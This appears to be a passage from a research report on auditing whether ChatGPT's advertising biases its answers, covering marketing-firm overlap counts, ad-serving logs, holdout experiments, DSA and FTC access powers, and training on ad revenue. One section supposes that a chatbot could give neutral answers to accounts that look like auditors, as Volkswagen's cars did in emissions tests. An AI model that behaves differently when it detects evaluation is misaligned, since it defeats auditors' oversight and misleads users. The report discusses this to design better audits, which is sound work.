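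The finding is still useful as a record of ChatGPT's first months with ads. The researchers call this the "first phase" and expect the ads to change. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) considers possible ads inside the answer itself, which users would find much harder to recognise. Adblock Plus makes an ad blocker, so it has a reason to stress this danger, but anyone who repeats the audit could check whether it has happened.

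If the researchers kept the answers, they might also be able to use the same data to test whether answers change when an ad appears. They ran each prompt about 380 times on average, so they could compare how often ChatGPT named a brand in answers to the same prompt with and without that brand's ad on the screen. With 3,602 ads and a naming rate of around 5%, this could detect a difference of about one percentage point, assuming the answers were independent of one another. Like a comparison of free accounts with and without ads, it would detect leaked ad text but not a general preference for advertisers.

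### How often the advertiser appears in the answer

Several marketing firms have checked whether the company in the ad also appears in the answer above it. The largest count is in SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026). The agency Seer Interactive published another in *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), and the Czech outlet Metro carried a press release about a third, by Marketing Miner.

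| Firm | Sample | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE Ranking (Deda) | 50,006 American prompts on 23 July 2026, with 12,974 ads | ChatGPT named the advertiser in 4.44% of cases and cited its website in 3.63% | Sells a tool that tracks ads in ChatGPT |
| Seer Interactive | About two weeks of clients' tracked prompts, with 3,697 ads | ChatGPT named the advertiser in 5.4% of cases and cited it in 3.3% | Runs ChatGPT ads for clients |
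| Marketing Miner (Metro) | 3,600 Czech queries, each run three times | The advertiser and the recommended brands differed in 89% of consumer conversations | Promotes tools for visibility in AI answers |

All three firms benefit if companies believe that buying an ad and appearing in the answer are separate problems, because a company may then pay for help with both. Marketing Miner's co-owner, for example, advises companies to use suitable tools to improve their visibility in the answers. The counts may still be accurate, and the two American ones roughly agree.

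Deda's count is the most reliable of the three because she gives the date, the number of prompts and the definition of each measure, though SE Ranking collected the data on a single day. Seer Interactive's count is harder to interpret. Seer gives 3,697 as the number of ads in one place and the number of advertisers in another, while its breakdown by industry implies about 51,000 ad views, so it is unclear what the 5.4% is a percentage of. Seer also revised its estimate of the share of answers with an ad from 7.1% to 38%. Marketing Miner's press release doesn't define a match, so its 11% overlap may not be comparable with the American figures.

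Another marketing firm, Floodlight, ran only 550 queries. If a quarter of them had shown an ad, as in SE Ranking's sample, Floodlight would have had about 140 ads to examine, and a 5% overlap would have been seven answers.

None of these samples represents what people in general ask ChatGPT. They also differ in the share of answers that carry an ad, which was 26% for SE Ranking, 77% in Seer's latest data and 74.7% for Marketing Miner. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses in June. In Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, a reporter with no ad services to sell saw an ad in about a fifth of new conversations, in tests the article describes as rough.

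Some of this variation comes from differences in date and country, and some from the questions used. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads in 72% of responses to prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300", and in about 13% of responses to prompts about qualities such as comfort. Overlap probably also depends on the question, so a firm that tracks software companies may get a different figure from one that tracks mattresses.

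### What the overlap counts leave out

Only 5% of ads were for an advertiser mentioned in the answer above the ad. The figure would be close to 100% if OpenAI guaranteed every advertiser such a mention, so the counts are evidence against this simplest form of favouritism.

A smaller tilt could easily exist, because the counts don't show how often ChatGPT would have named the same brands if they hadn't paid. SE Ranking's 4.44%, or about 576 answers, is consistent with no recommendation skew if ChatGPT would have named those advertisers just as often without payment. If the rate without payment would have been 2.22%, the same result means payment doubled their exposure, and if 8%, it means advertising reduced it.

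ChatGPT might name these advertisers very rarely without payment, because many of them are unlikely answers to the questions. Deda found that 14.35% of ads were no more related to the question than an ad paired with a random question. Someone who asked about subscribing to the *Star-Ledger*, a newspaper, saw an ad for TXU Energy, a Texas electricity company. One comparison site, BestMoney, placed at least 13.56% of the ads, and people who ask which product to buy rarely want a comparison site. In the Czech sample, almost half of the ads came from firms whose websites get fewer than 10,000 visits a month from search engines, by Marketing Miner's estimate. If ChatGPT would normally name such advertisers in 1% of answers, an overlap of 4.44% would be a large skew.

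Advertisers may also choose to appear where ChatGPT doesn't recommend them. Seer Interactive tells brands missing from an answer that they can use an ad to appear there while they work on their organic visibility. If many brands follow this advice, the overlap between advertised and recommended brands will be low even if paying makes ChatGPT more likely to recommend them.

Deda used a baseline for relevance, comparing each ad's similarity to its own question with its similarity to random questions, but did not report a similar baseline for brand names. Random pairing wouldn't be enough for brand names, because a travel company is more likely to appear in answers about travel whether or not it advertises. SE Ranking could instead compare its 1,159 advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise, and include the 37,032 answers that carried no ad.

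A high overlap between advertisers and cited sources would be equally hard to interpret. In SE Ranking's earlier study of Google's AI Mode, the advertiser's website was among the cited sources in 11.53% of cases, about three times the figure for ChatGPT. Google may favour its advertisers, but those advertisers may also be better known, or AI Mode's answers may cite more websites than ChatGPT's.

Changes in overlap have the same problem. In about two weeks, Seer's figure for advertisers named in the answer rose from 5.0% to 5.4%, which could easily be chance. Its figure for advertisers cited as a source rose more, from 2.0% to 3.3%, but Seer also reports that a wider set of brands had started buying ads. The new advertisers may have been companies that ChatGPT already cited more often than the earlier ones.

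Marketing Miner reports that, for a number of sensitive queries, ChatGPT chose an ad and sent it to the browser but hid it before the user could see it. An auditor who recorded only the screen would class those answers as free of ads and could underestimate the effect of any leaked ad text. Saving the data that the browser receives as well as a screenshot would be safer.

### Two claims about changes over time

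Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* covers 206,412 responses about 43 brands, from 14 November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Answers cited an average of 5.7 sources in late November and 10.4 from about 1 December, 46 days before OpenAI announced its plans for ads. Seer calls this a "smoking gun" and concludes that OpenAI was making its answers look more credible to prepare for advertising. It also argues that OpenAI deliberately made brands less visible in the answers so that companies would have to buy ads.

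The visibility figures give this second argument little support. Seer's visibility rate, presumably the share of answers that named the tracked brand, rose from 41.3% in late November to 46.2% in December. It averaged 43.7% in the first half of January, still higher than in November, and fell to 37.3% only in the last few days before the announcement. Seer also reports that 55.8% of the brands, or 24 of 43, lost visibility. If each brand had been equally likely to gain or lose, the chance of at least 24 losing would have been more than one in four. The average loss of 4.2 percentage points was statistically significant, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't identify the cause.

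The shift towards shopping in Seer's data may have come from Seer or its clients, because a tracking tool sends its own questions. The share of queries Seer classed as "evaluation" rose by 5.5 percentage points, "advice" queries rose by 2.1, and less commercial queries fell by 10.9. Seer takes this as a sign that ChatGPT was giving priority to the questions advertisers pay most for. But if Seer or its clients added more shopping questions in December, that alone could have changed the number of citations and the visibility of brands.

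The data also can't show favouritism towards advertisers, because OpenAI didn't begin running ads until 9 February, more than two weeks after Seer's data ends. At most, Seer could have found influence through staff decisions, with OpenAI changing answers about every brand with future advertising in mind.

OpenAI was changing ChatGPT in other ways during those weeks. Gizmodo's *Disgruntled ChatGPT Users Think Ads Have Rolled Out* reports that on 3 December a subscriber complained online about shopping links to the retailer Target in an answer about Windows encryption. The links looked like ads but weren't, and Target had recently announced that ChatGPT users would soon be able to connect to its online store. OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.2, in December. Around the time of the ad announcement, the software developer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's pricing page listed GPT-5.2 Thinking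 for every type of account. GPT-5.2 came too late to explain a jump on 1 December, but it could have contributed to the later changes in visibility.

An update can greatly change the number of citations without changing how ChatGPT ranks brands. Suppose ChatGPT cites 11.4 sources on average when it searches the web and none when it doesn't. If it searches for half of all questions, the average across all answers is 5.7 citations. If an update raises that share to 91%, the average rises to 10.4, which matches Seer's figures.

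The second claim is that citations fell by 41% after the ads launched and then recovered. If this is accurate, an update could explain it in the same way. In the example, ChatGPT would only have to go from searching for 91% of questions to 54%, and a later update could reverse that. Advertising explains the whole sequence less naturally, because OpenAI would have had to increase citations to prepare for ads, cut them once the ads arrived, and then restore them while still expanding its ad business.

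The updates could still have been related to advertising, since a company can change its search system for commercial reasons. But both claims rely on averages across brands. An update that made ChatGPT search more often would affect advertisers and other brands about equally, so comparing the two groups before and after each update would provide better evidence.

### Companies that could make the comparison

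Some companies already hold much of the data this comparison needs. Between 22 July and 19 August, Evertune collected about two million ChatGPT responses to 3,850 prompts, or roughly 520 per prompt, and recorded more than 230,000 ads from about 3,200 brands. Its article covers the ads but not which brands ChatGPT recommended. Evertune could check whether ChatGPT named brands more often after their ads first appeared halfway through the period. Some of those dates would be wrong, because the first ad Evertune saw might not have been the first one the brand bought. Evertune also sells ChatGPT ad campaigns, so other researchers would need to see the data before relying on its result.

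SE Ranking ran its own ChatGPT ads for about two weeks in four countries, so it knows exactly when it paid. The ads received more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks but few sign-ups. Deda doesn't report whether ChatGPT recommended SE Ranking more often during those weeks. One company's campaign couldn't establish whether ads affect recommendations, but agencies could combine data from many campaigns. Seer Interactive runs ads for its clients and tracks how often ChatGPT names them, so it should know both when they paid and whether their recommendations changed.

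In the closest published experiment, *GEOHunter* (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor of generative engine optimisation and probed AI assistants to study how the vendor's network reaches them. The money went to the vendor and not to an assistant's maker, so the experiment doesn't test answer independence. But because the company didn't exist, earlier fame can't explain why an assistant mentions it. An auditor who bought ChatGPT ads could get much the same advantage by advertising a brand that had only just launched.

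## What ad-serving logs would show and who can obtain them

Marketing firms can count how often ChatGPT names a brand, but they usually have to guess when the brand was paying for ads, and they can't see what the model received before it answered. OpenAI's ad-serving log shows when the brand was paying, and its other systems presumably record the model's input and reply. An auditor with both sets of records could quickly answer some questions that would take months to answer from outside.

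### What each record would need to contain

The ad-serving log records ads, so it isn't enough by itself to check a promise about answers. OpenAI says it runs ads and answers on separate systems, so the auditor needs an identifier that links the entries for the same request. A similar identifier may already exist. Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* describes ChatGPT traffic from the phones of consenting research panel members. Each ad arrived with a request number and a stable account number for the advertiser.

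For someone asking about mattresses, a complete record would contain these fields:

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Times when the system assembled the input, wrote the answer and chose the ad | Could this ad have affected this answer? |
| Plan, country and ad settings | Do users with ads get different instructions or search rankings? |
| Model version | Did a tilt begin with a new model? |
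| Full input, including the system prompt, memories and tool results | Did ad text or an instruction about sponsors reach the model? |
| Sources retrieved, with their scores and order | Did a brand's pages move up when it started paying? |
| The answer | Which mattresses did the model recommend, and how warmly? |
| Ads considered, with their scores | Which brands competed for this conversation and lost? |
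| Bids and spending | Do bigger spenders do better in the answers? |
| The winning ad, and whether it appeared on the screen | Which later answers could its text have affected? |
| Experiment labels | Was this user in a test with different rules? |

Timestamps in the logs would show whether OpenAI chooses an ad before or after ChatGPT writes the answer. If the system assembled the model's input before it chose the ad, the ad's text can't have been in that input. But ChatGPT may call the model several times while answering a shopping question, adding new search results each time, so the log needs an entry for every call. Ads that have already appeared could also enter the inputs for the user's later questions, so the auditor should search those inputs for each ad's headline and description.

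Outsiders can recover some of the timing themselves. Buchodi found that each ad carries four encrypted tokens whose creation time anyone can read. The token in one Home Depot link was created at 11:30:08, 95 seconds before the browser opened the store's page. An auditor could compare such times with when the answer's words arrived. This would show roughly when OpenAI prepared the ad, but not whether the chat model received the ad's text.

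Ads that arrive through other companies' tools are harder to find in the input. EasyList, a list that ad blockers use, matched only 4.5% of the ad links that Pouryousef and colleagues collected. The log should therefore keep tool results in full, so auditors can search them again as they learn to recognise more ads.

The full input is the most valuable field because it allows a replay. If an auditor found 50 inputs that contained ad text, OpenAI could run each one through the original model version 100 times with the text and 100 times without it. This is counterfactual prompting on real conversations, and it would show whether the ad text changed the recommendations. OpenAI would have to keep old model versions available.

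An auditor could also use records of the losing ads. When two mattress brands have almost the same score in an auction, chance largely decides which one wins. The auditor could collect many such near-ties and check whether the winner appears in the assistant's next answer more often than the narrow loser. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Both brands are advertisers of similar relevance, so neither fame nor the topic should explain a gap. The comparison would detect ad text leaking into answers, but it would miss a general preference for advertisers because both brands would benefit from it.

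Experiment labels matter because companies often try changes on a few users first. If OpenAI tested a sponsor-friendly system prompt on 1% of accounts for a week, an outside audit would almost certainly miss it.

An auditor could work from a random sample instead of every record. Ritendra Datta, an engineer who helped build the ad system, told AdExchanger that ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", so a sample of one in 10,000 would still yield well over 100,000 records a day.

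### What the records would miss

A log records which model version wrote an answer, but not why that version recommends one brand over another. If the bias came from training, the rest of the log might contain no sign of it. The auditor would need the training examples and the signals OpenAI used to reward good replies, and might still struggle to tell whether a reward meant for helpfulness had in practice rewarded sales.

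The logs would also contain little information about staff decisions. Experiment labels might show that OpenAI had tested longer shopping answers, but emails and meeting notes would be better evidence of whether it did so to sell more ads.

Even for the other channels, ordinary logs can't separate the effect of payment from that of a product launch in the same week. The company can deal with this better than anyone else because it can run an experiment on its own users.

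### The strongest test a company could publish

The best starting point is an ad holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who see no ads. Facebook kept one for years, and in 2024 Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used it to compare how much people with and without ads valued the service. They surveyed 53,166 people and found no significant difference. Their work shows that a company can maintain a long-running holdout and let economists publish results from it, though the study measured users' welfare and not the neutrality of the content.

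Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was piloting "geo-based incrementality tests" with the analytics firms Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. In these tests, a brand advertises in some regions but not others, and the firm compares the brand's sales between the two groups. OpenAI could use the same regions to compare how often ChatGPT recommends the brand.

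A test of the answers would work better if the ad system kept running in the holdout and recorded which ad it would have shown. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer proposed this method, known as ghost ads, in 2017 to measure whether advertising works. Most conversations carry no ad, so comparing all of them dilutes any effect of leaked ad text. If three in a hundred conversations carry an ad, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in those conversations would take about 280,000 answers per group when comparing all conversations. It would take only about 290 per group if the company compared conversations that had an ad with holdout conversations that would have had one. Collecting those 290 would require about 9,700 conversations per group.

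The company should examine both the answer above the ad and the answer after it. It should use only the first ad or ghost ad in each conversation, because later ads may depend on answers that the first one had already changed.

It should also attach each brand's weekly spending. In this made-up example, the figures are the share of answers that name a mattress brand:

| | Weeks without spending | Weeks with spending |
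|---|---|---|
| Users who see ads | 18% | 21% |
| Ad holdout | 18% | 20% |

Comparing the two groups only in the paid weeks would show a tilt of one point. But the brand also gained two points among people who saw no ads. Publicity might explain that rise, or OpenAI might have let payment affect a search index that both groups share. To find out which, OpenAI could agree with its largest advertisers to run their campaigns in randomly chosen weeks. An outside auditor can arrange this too, but with a few small brands.

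However, pausing a campaign doesn't end the relationship. If OpenAI favoured a car maker because it was a valued customer, it would probably keep doing so in weeks without ads. The published results should therefore include similar brands that have never advertised. Comparing bigger and smaller spenders wouldn't be enough on its own, because models in the flight-booking experiment favoured sponsors largely regardless of the commission.

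Like any holdout, this test would miss bias from training, but it would be far better evidence than OpenAI has offered. In May 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT ads are now open to small businesses* noted that the company had provided nothing to support its ads chief Asad Awan's claim that ads do not influence the "core organic model".

### What European law will require from January 2027

The European Union has the broadest access rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on the largest services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well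 above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they do not yet bind it in December 2026.

One of those duties is to publish a searchable ad library, which OpenAI does not seem to have done yet. According to TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, the library must show each ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. Each entry has to stay up for a year after the ad last runs.

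The library would give auditors a much better list of advertisers than outside counts, which currently disagree. Sheena, in *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies*, reports that the research firm Sensor Tower had counted 820 American advertisers on 29 July, but SE Ranking had seen 1,159 in a single day's prompts six days earlier. An auditor could use the library's dates to compare recommendations of a brand before and after its first European ad, without treating brands as non-advertisers just because nobody had seen their ads.

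But the required entries do not include spending, users' questions or ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI removes an ad because it breaks the law or the company's rules, the library must leave out the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Auditors should therefore save copies of the entries regularly. European results may not apply fully to the United States, because ads in the European Economic Area were not personalised at first, according to Search Engine Journal.

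The DSA's labelling rule may not cover ChatGPT, because it applies to "online platforms" and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The rule, in Article 26, requires each ad to show that it is an ad, whose it is and why the user is seeing it. TNW pointed out that Article 26's ban on targeting ads with sensitive data has the same gap. A hidden payment for a recommendation could still break EU consumer law, which since 2022 has banned undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results.

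Article 40(4) of the DSA will be one of two routes to data for researchers. Academics and some non-profit researchers can use it to apply for internal data through the national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Biased mattress advice isn't an obvious fit, but the DSA's list of fundamental rights includes a high level of consumer protection, so a researcher could argue that hidden advertising in the answers threatens it. The Commission's detailed rules on this access mention A/B test results among the data researchers might request, and an ad holdout is a kind of A/B test.

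Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the same DSA article to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. Someone could similarly investigate whether ChatGPT cites publishers more often when they advertise.

The second route, Article 40(12), covers publicly accessible data and is open to a wider group of researchers. It may be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most ChatGPT conversations are private.

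Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes yearly outside audits as checks on a company's risk assessments and its measures to reduce those risks. Critics have asked for audits with a different purpose. An auditor would test answer independence only if it came up as one of the risks. OpenAI will also pay the auditor. The first companies under the DSA published their audit reports about 15 months after their duties began, and on that schedule OpenAI's first report would come out in spring 2028.

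The Commission will have the strongest powers and could demand the whole linked log. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the DSA.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and the user figure behind the designation counts only its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't, an answer about mattresses that draws on the web would be covered, but one generated without a web search might not be, even though the same ad could appear below both.

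### What American and British regulators can demand

Researchers in the United States have no equivalent right, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can order companies to file special reports without first suspecting them of an offence. In September 2025, it sent such orders to OpenAI and six other companies about companion chatbots and asked, among other things, how they made money from user engagement. It could use the same power to ask for ad-serving logs and holdout results. If it suspects a company of deceiving people, it can also issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. In both cases the records go to the FTC, which must protect trade secrets.

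The FTC could test OpenAI's claim, in the heading of its launch announcement, that ads "don't change ChatGPT answers". Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to mislead, so an accidental bias in the answers could be enough. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, so it could ask what evidence OpenAI had in February 2026, even before anyone had found a biased answer.

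The FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, is a close precedent. LendEDU told readers that payments did not affect its rankings, but the FTC alleged that companies could buy higher positions. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. A case against an AI company would be harder if the bias came from training, because there might be no sale of a ranking to point to. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this sort, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

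British regulators have stronger powers over Google than over OpenAI. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how the company behaves. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the CMA proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in those two AI features.

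The CMA can also order a designated company to run a specific test. It could in principle make Google run an ad holdout in AI Mode and hand over the answers from both groups. The CMA does not appear to have designated OpenAI, so it couldn't use this power on ChatGPT, although British consumer law on misleading claims still applies there.

### Privacy, trade secrets and company-selected data

OpenAI could reasonably object that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and never agreed to let an auditor read those conversations. Removing names wouldn't fully protect their privacy, because the details of a conversation can identify someone. But most of the tests don't require anyone to read whole conversations. Software can count brand names and search the inputs for ad text, and the auditor can limit the sample to shopping questions.

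OpenAI already lets some outsiders read chats. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media found that hundreds of people hired through contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*. Users may well object to either contractors or auditors reading their chats, but OpenAI can't easily argue that controlled access is impossible when it already gives contractors access for its own purposes.

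The usual compromise is a secure access room, where approved researchers analyse the data on the company's or a third party's computers, can't copy anything out, and have their results checked before release. Statistical offices have long used such rooms for census and tax records, and the EU's rules for vetted researchers provide for them. Other researchers can't easily check the work, so a second team should be able to rerun the analysis on the same stored data.

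The room also helps protect trade secrets. Advertisers don't want rivals to learn their bids, and OpenAI doesn't want to publish its system prompt. An auditor could replace brand names with codes, group spending into bands, and report only whether the system prompt mentions advertisers. The DSA lets a company ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose confidential information, but the company must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. This seems fair, since trade secrets justify controlling who sees the data but are a poor reason to withhold it from everyone.

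Auditors face a harder problem when the company selects the data. In 2021, researchers learned that Facebook had left about half of its American users out of a data set it had given them about the links people shared. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook blamed a technical error, but the omission had already affected other people's research.

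To reduce this risk, the auditor should draw the random sample rather than accept one from the company. The auditor could also ask ChatGPT questions from known accounts and check that the same questions, answers and ads appear in the log. A regulator might also be able to compare OpenAI's records with those of Magnite and PubMatic. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers use those two companies' software to set budgets and place bids.

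Users are another source. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has had an ad controls page since the February launch, where users can manage their history and interests and delete their ad data. Europeans can also request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Volunteers could pass these records to an auditor, though the records would probably not include the bids or the system prompt.

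### Legal risks for researchers who test from outside

Researchers who audit ChatGPT without waiting for logs face legal risks. OpenAI's terms of use require people to register with accurate information and forbid automated extraction of ChatGPT's output. A sock puppet audit could break both rules. The most likely penalty is losing the accounts, which can end a study. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers.

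Criminal hacking law is less of a threat to researchers in the United States than it was. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* explains that the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, and that the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would avoid charging good-faith security researchers under it. The paper raises more concern about anti-fraud law. It describes how three researchers planned to test online age checks using disguises and various ID cards. They took care to avoid unauthorised access, but then found that anti-fraud law was the real obstacle, partly because the tests would involve presenting false information to the system.

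Federal wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic networks. A researcher who invents a shopper to study mattress recommendations isn't trying to obtain either, and some earlier writers thought this meant the law didn't apply. The three authors disagree and see a deeper legal problem. Prosecution over a mattress audit still seems unlikely, but a university's lawyers might refuse to approve one while the law is unclear.

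Auditors can reduce the risk by recruiting real users or using accounts in their own names. If ChatGPT questions an account's age, they shouldn't upload false identity documents, which separate laws cover. They should also avoid clicking ads, because many advertisers pay for each click.

European researchers may have more protection. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data and its ad library was inadequate. In the United States, Longpre and colleagues called in 2024 for legal protection and technical access for people who examine AI systems. OpenAI could provide some of this without a new law by exempting registered audits from its ban on automated queries, much as many companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws.

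## Whether outsiders can verify an internal firewall

An auditor who could send ChatGPT a million questions would learn a lot about its answers, but little about how OpenAI's staff and software could change them. Suppose the advertising staff at one company have no way to affect its assistant's answers, while those at another could change the system prompt at any time but never have. If both assistants recommend the same mattresses equally often, an auditor can't distinguish the two companies by testing the answers.

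A firewall prevents advertisers from changing an assistant's answers. Without one, users depend on the company's restraint, which may not last if revenue falls. OpenAI tells users that advertisers have "no ability" to shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. One proven case of an advertiser buying a recommendation would refute this claim, but no number of answers free of advertiser influence would prove it, because tests record only what happened, not what could happen.

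### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor looks for something recognisable in a single answer, such as an odd phrase that appears only in a brand's ad, and finds it in none of 3,000 independent answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

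An auditor who finds no advertiser influence in 3,000 answers can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

The rule works only for events the auditor can recognise one at a time. If payment raises a mattress brand's share of answers from 20% to 22%, no single answer is visibly wrong. The auditor then needs an equivalence test and a much larger sample.

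The limit also applies only to the kinds of question in the sample. Suppose a company favoured one car maker only when people in one state asked about family cars. If those questions made up one in 10,000 product questions, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 74% chance of containing none. Sampling brands has the same weakness. If OpenAI favoured ten of its 100,000 advertisers, an audit of 100 advertisers chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. Starting with the largest advertisers would improve the odds, since a company has the most reason to please them.

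### Special treatment during the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. An AI company could similarly give neutral answers to accounts that behave like auditors, such as new accounts that ask about dozens of brands in a row. Software meant to stop bots could also have this effect by accident. There is no public evidence that any company has done this deliberately.

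Measurements on ordinary roads helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on laboratory emissions tests. An auditor can run a similar check on a chatbot by collecting answers from volunteers' own conversations and comparing them with the answers the auditor's accounts received to similar questions. If the volunteers' answers favor a brand much more, the auditor should find out why before relying on the results from the auditor's accounts.

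### How ad income could shape a model through training

Training is the hardest channel to check, because it leaves no ad text or sponsor instruction to find. Developers usually refine a model by scoring several replies to the same question and adjusting the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what people will prefer, and anything that changes the scores can affect every later answer.

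Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, describe how advertising could enter those scores. They work for the Alibaba group that runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, and they designed their method to place ads inside answers. The current model first answers users' questions while the company records which ads lead to clicks or purchases. From these records, a predictor learns how likely a given reply is to earn a click for each ad. The method then scores every reply y in a situation s as

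R(s, b, y) = Σᵢ bᵢ f̂ᵢ(y, s) + λΩ(y)

Here bᵢ is advertiser i's bid and f̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of a click on its ad. The last term penalizes replies that break the rules on how ads may appear. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the best-scoring reply more likely and the clearly worse ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with clicks on the new model's replies.

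In a made-up example, one advertiser bids $2 per click. A reply that suggests flipping the old mattress has a 1% chance of earning a click, so it scores 2 cents. A reply that compares three new mattresses has a 6% chance, so it scores 12 cents. Training would favour the comparison even if flipping the mattress was the better advice.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, with language models standing in for users. Their finished model receives the competing ads and bids in its input, where an inspector could find them. But if a company left the ads out of the input and scored replies by clicks or income, the model could learn which kinds of reply make money.

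Such a model might advise people to buy something more often, or steer conversations towards subjects that attract expensive ads. It could do this without favouring advertisers over their rivals, so comparing how it treats the two groups would show no difference, and no log entry would connect the change to any advertiser.

Training on clicks could also produce a preference for particular brands. If people click a brand's ad more often when the answer above it praises the brand, the scores would reward praise for whichever brands were advertising at the time. Those brands might keep the advantage long after they stopped paying.

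A company that wanted to sell individual recommendations would probably not train them into its model. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdSteer* that training ties a model to a fixed list of ads, so the company has to retrain it whenever the list changes. Because advertisers join and leave constantly, a gradual and perhaps unintended drift towards selling is the more realistic concern.

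### Profit as a test that changes have to pass

Amazon's product search may have drifted in this way. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019), retail executives wanted the search ranking to factor in each product's profit. Amazon's lawyers rejected adding profit directly to the algorithm, so the executives added it to the measures Amazon used to judge proposed changes.

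Engineers tested each change to the ranking formula for weeks on a sample of shoppers, and a review committee sent some changes back because they lowered the profit measure. The formula still didn't contain profit, but the changes that passed review tended to increase profit. Someone who worked on the project called the new variables "proxies" for profit, but an outside observer might not have recognised them as proxies.

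Amazon denied the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Search Engine Land's *Report alleges Amazon manipulating search results to boost its products, profit* quotes a statement in which Amazon said it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability, and that profitability was "just one metric" it considered. Amazon told The Wall Street Journal that it had recently made same-day deliveries easier to find even though this hurt profits. The sources didn't know how much Amazon's own brands had gained, and the new variables may also have been good for customers.

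The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can truthfully deny that profit is in its formula while using profit to choose between formulas. OpenAI could do the same by comparing the ad income from several candidate models before deciding which to release. There is no evidence that it does, and Asad Awan, the head of its ads product, has said that answer independence extends to training. But an inspector would have to examine the criteria for releasing a model as well as its training data.

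Rewarding commercial success can also have unwanted side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models on audience feedback in simulations of sales, elections and social media. In all three, gains in performance came with more harmful behaviour. Because the models' task was to win over an audience, the result is a reason for caution about training an assistant on sales, but it isn't evidence about ChatGPT.

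Outsiders can look for this kind of drift by putting the same questions to each new model and counting how often it suggests repairing something, using a free alternative or buying nothing. A steady fall would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't show the cause. To find the cause, the company could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward includes the suspect signal, and compare their answers. This applies the idea of counterfactual prompting to training, and only someone with the company's data and computers can do it.

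### Influence that does not look like an ad

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers: mentioning a product, framing a subject, steering what the user does next, and shaping preferences over time. They expect each tier to be harder to detect than the one before. For example, an answer that presents back pain mainly as a mattress problem would help mattress makers without naming one.

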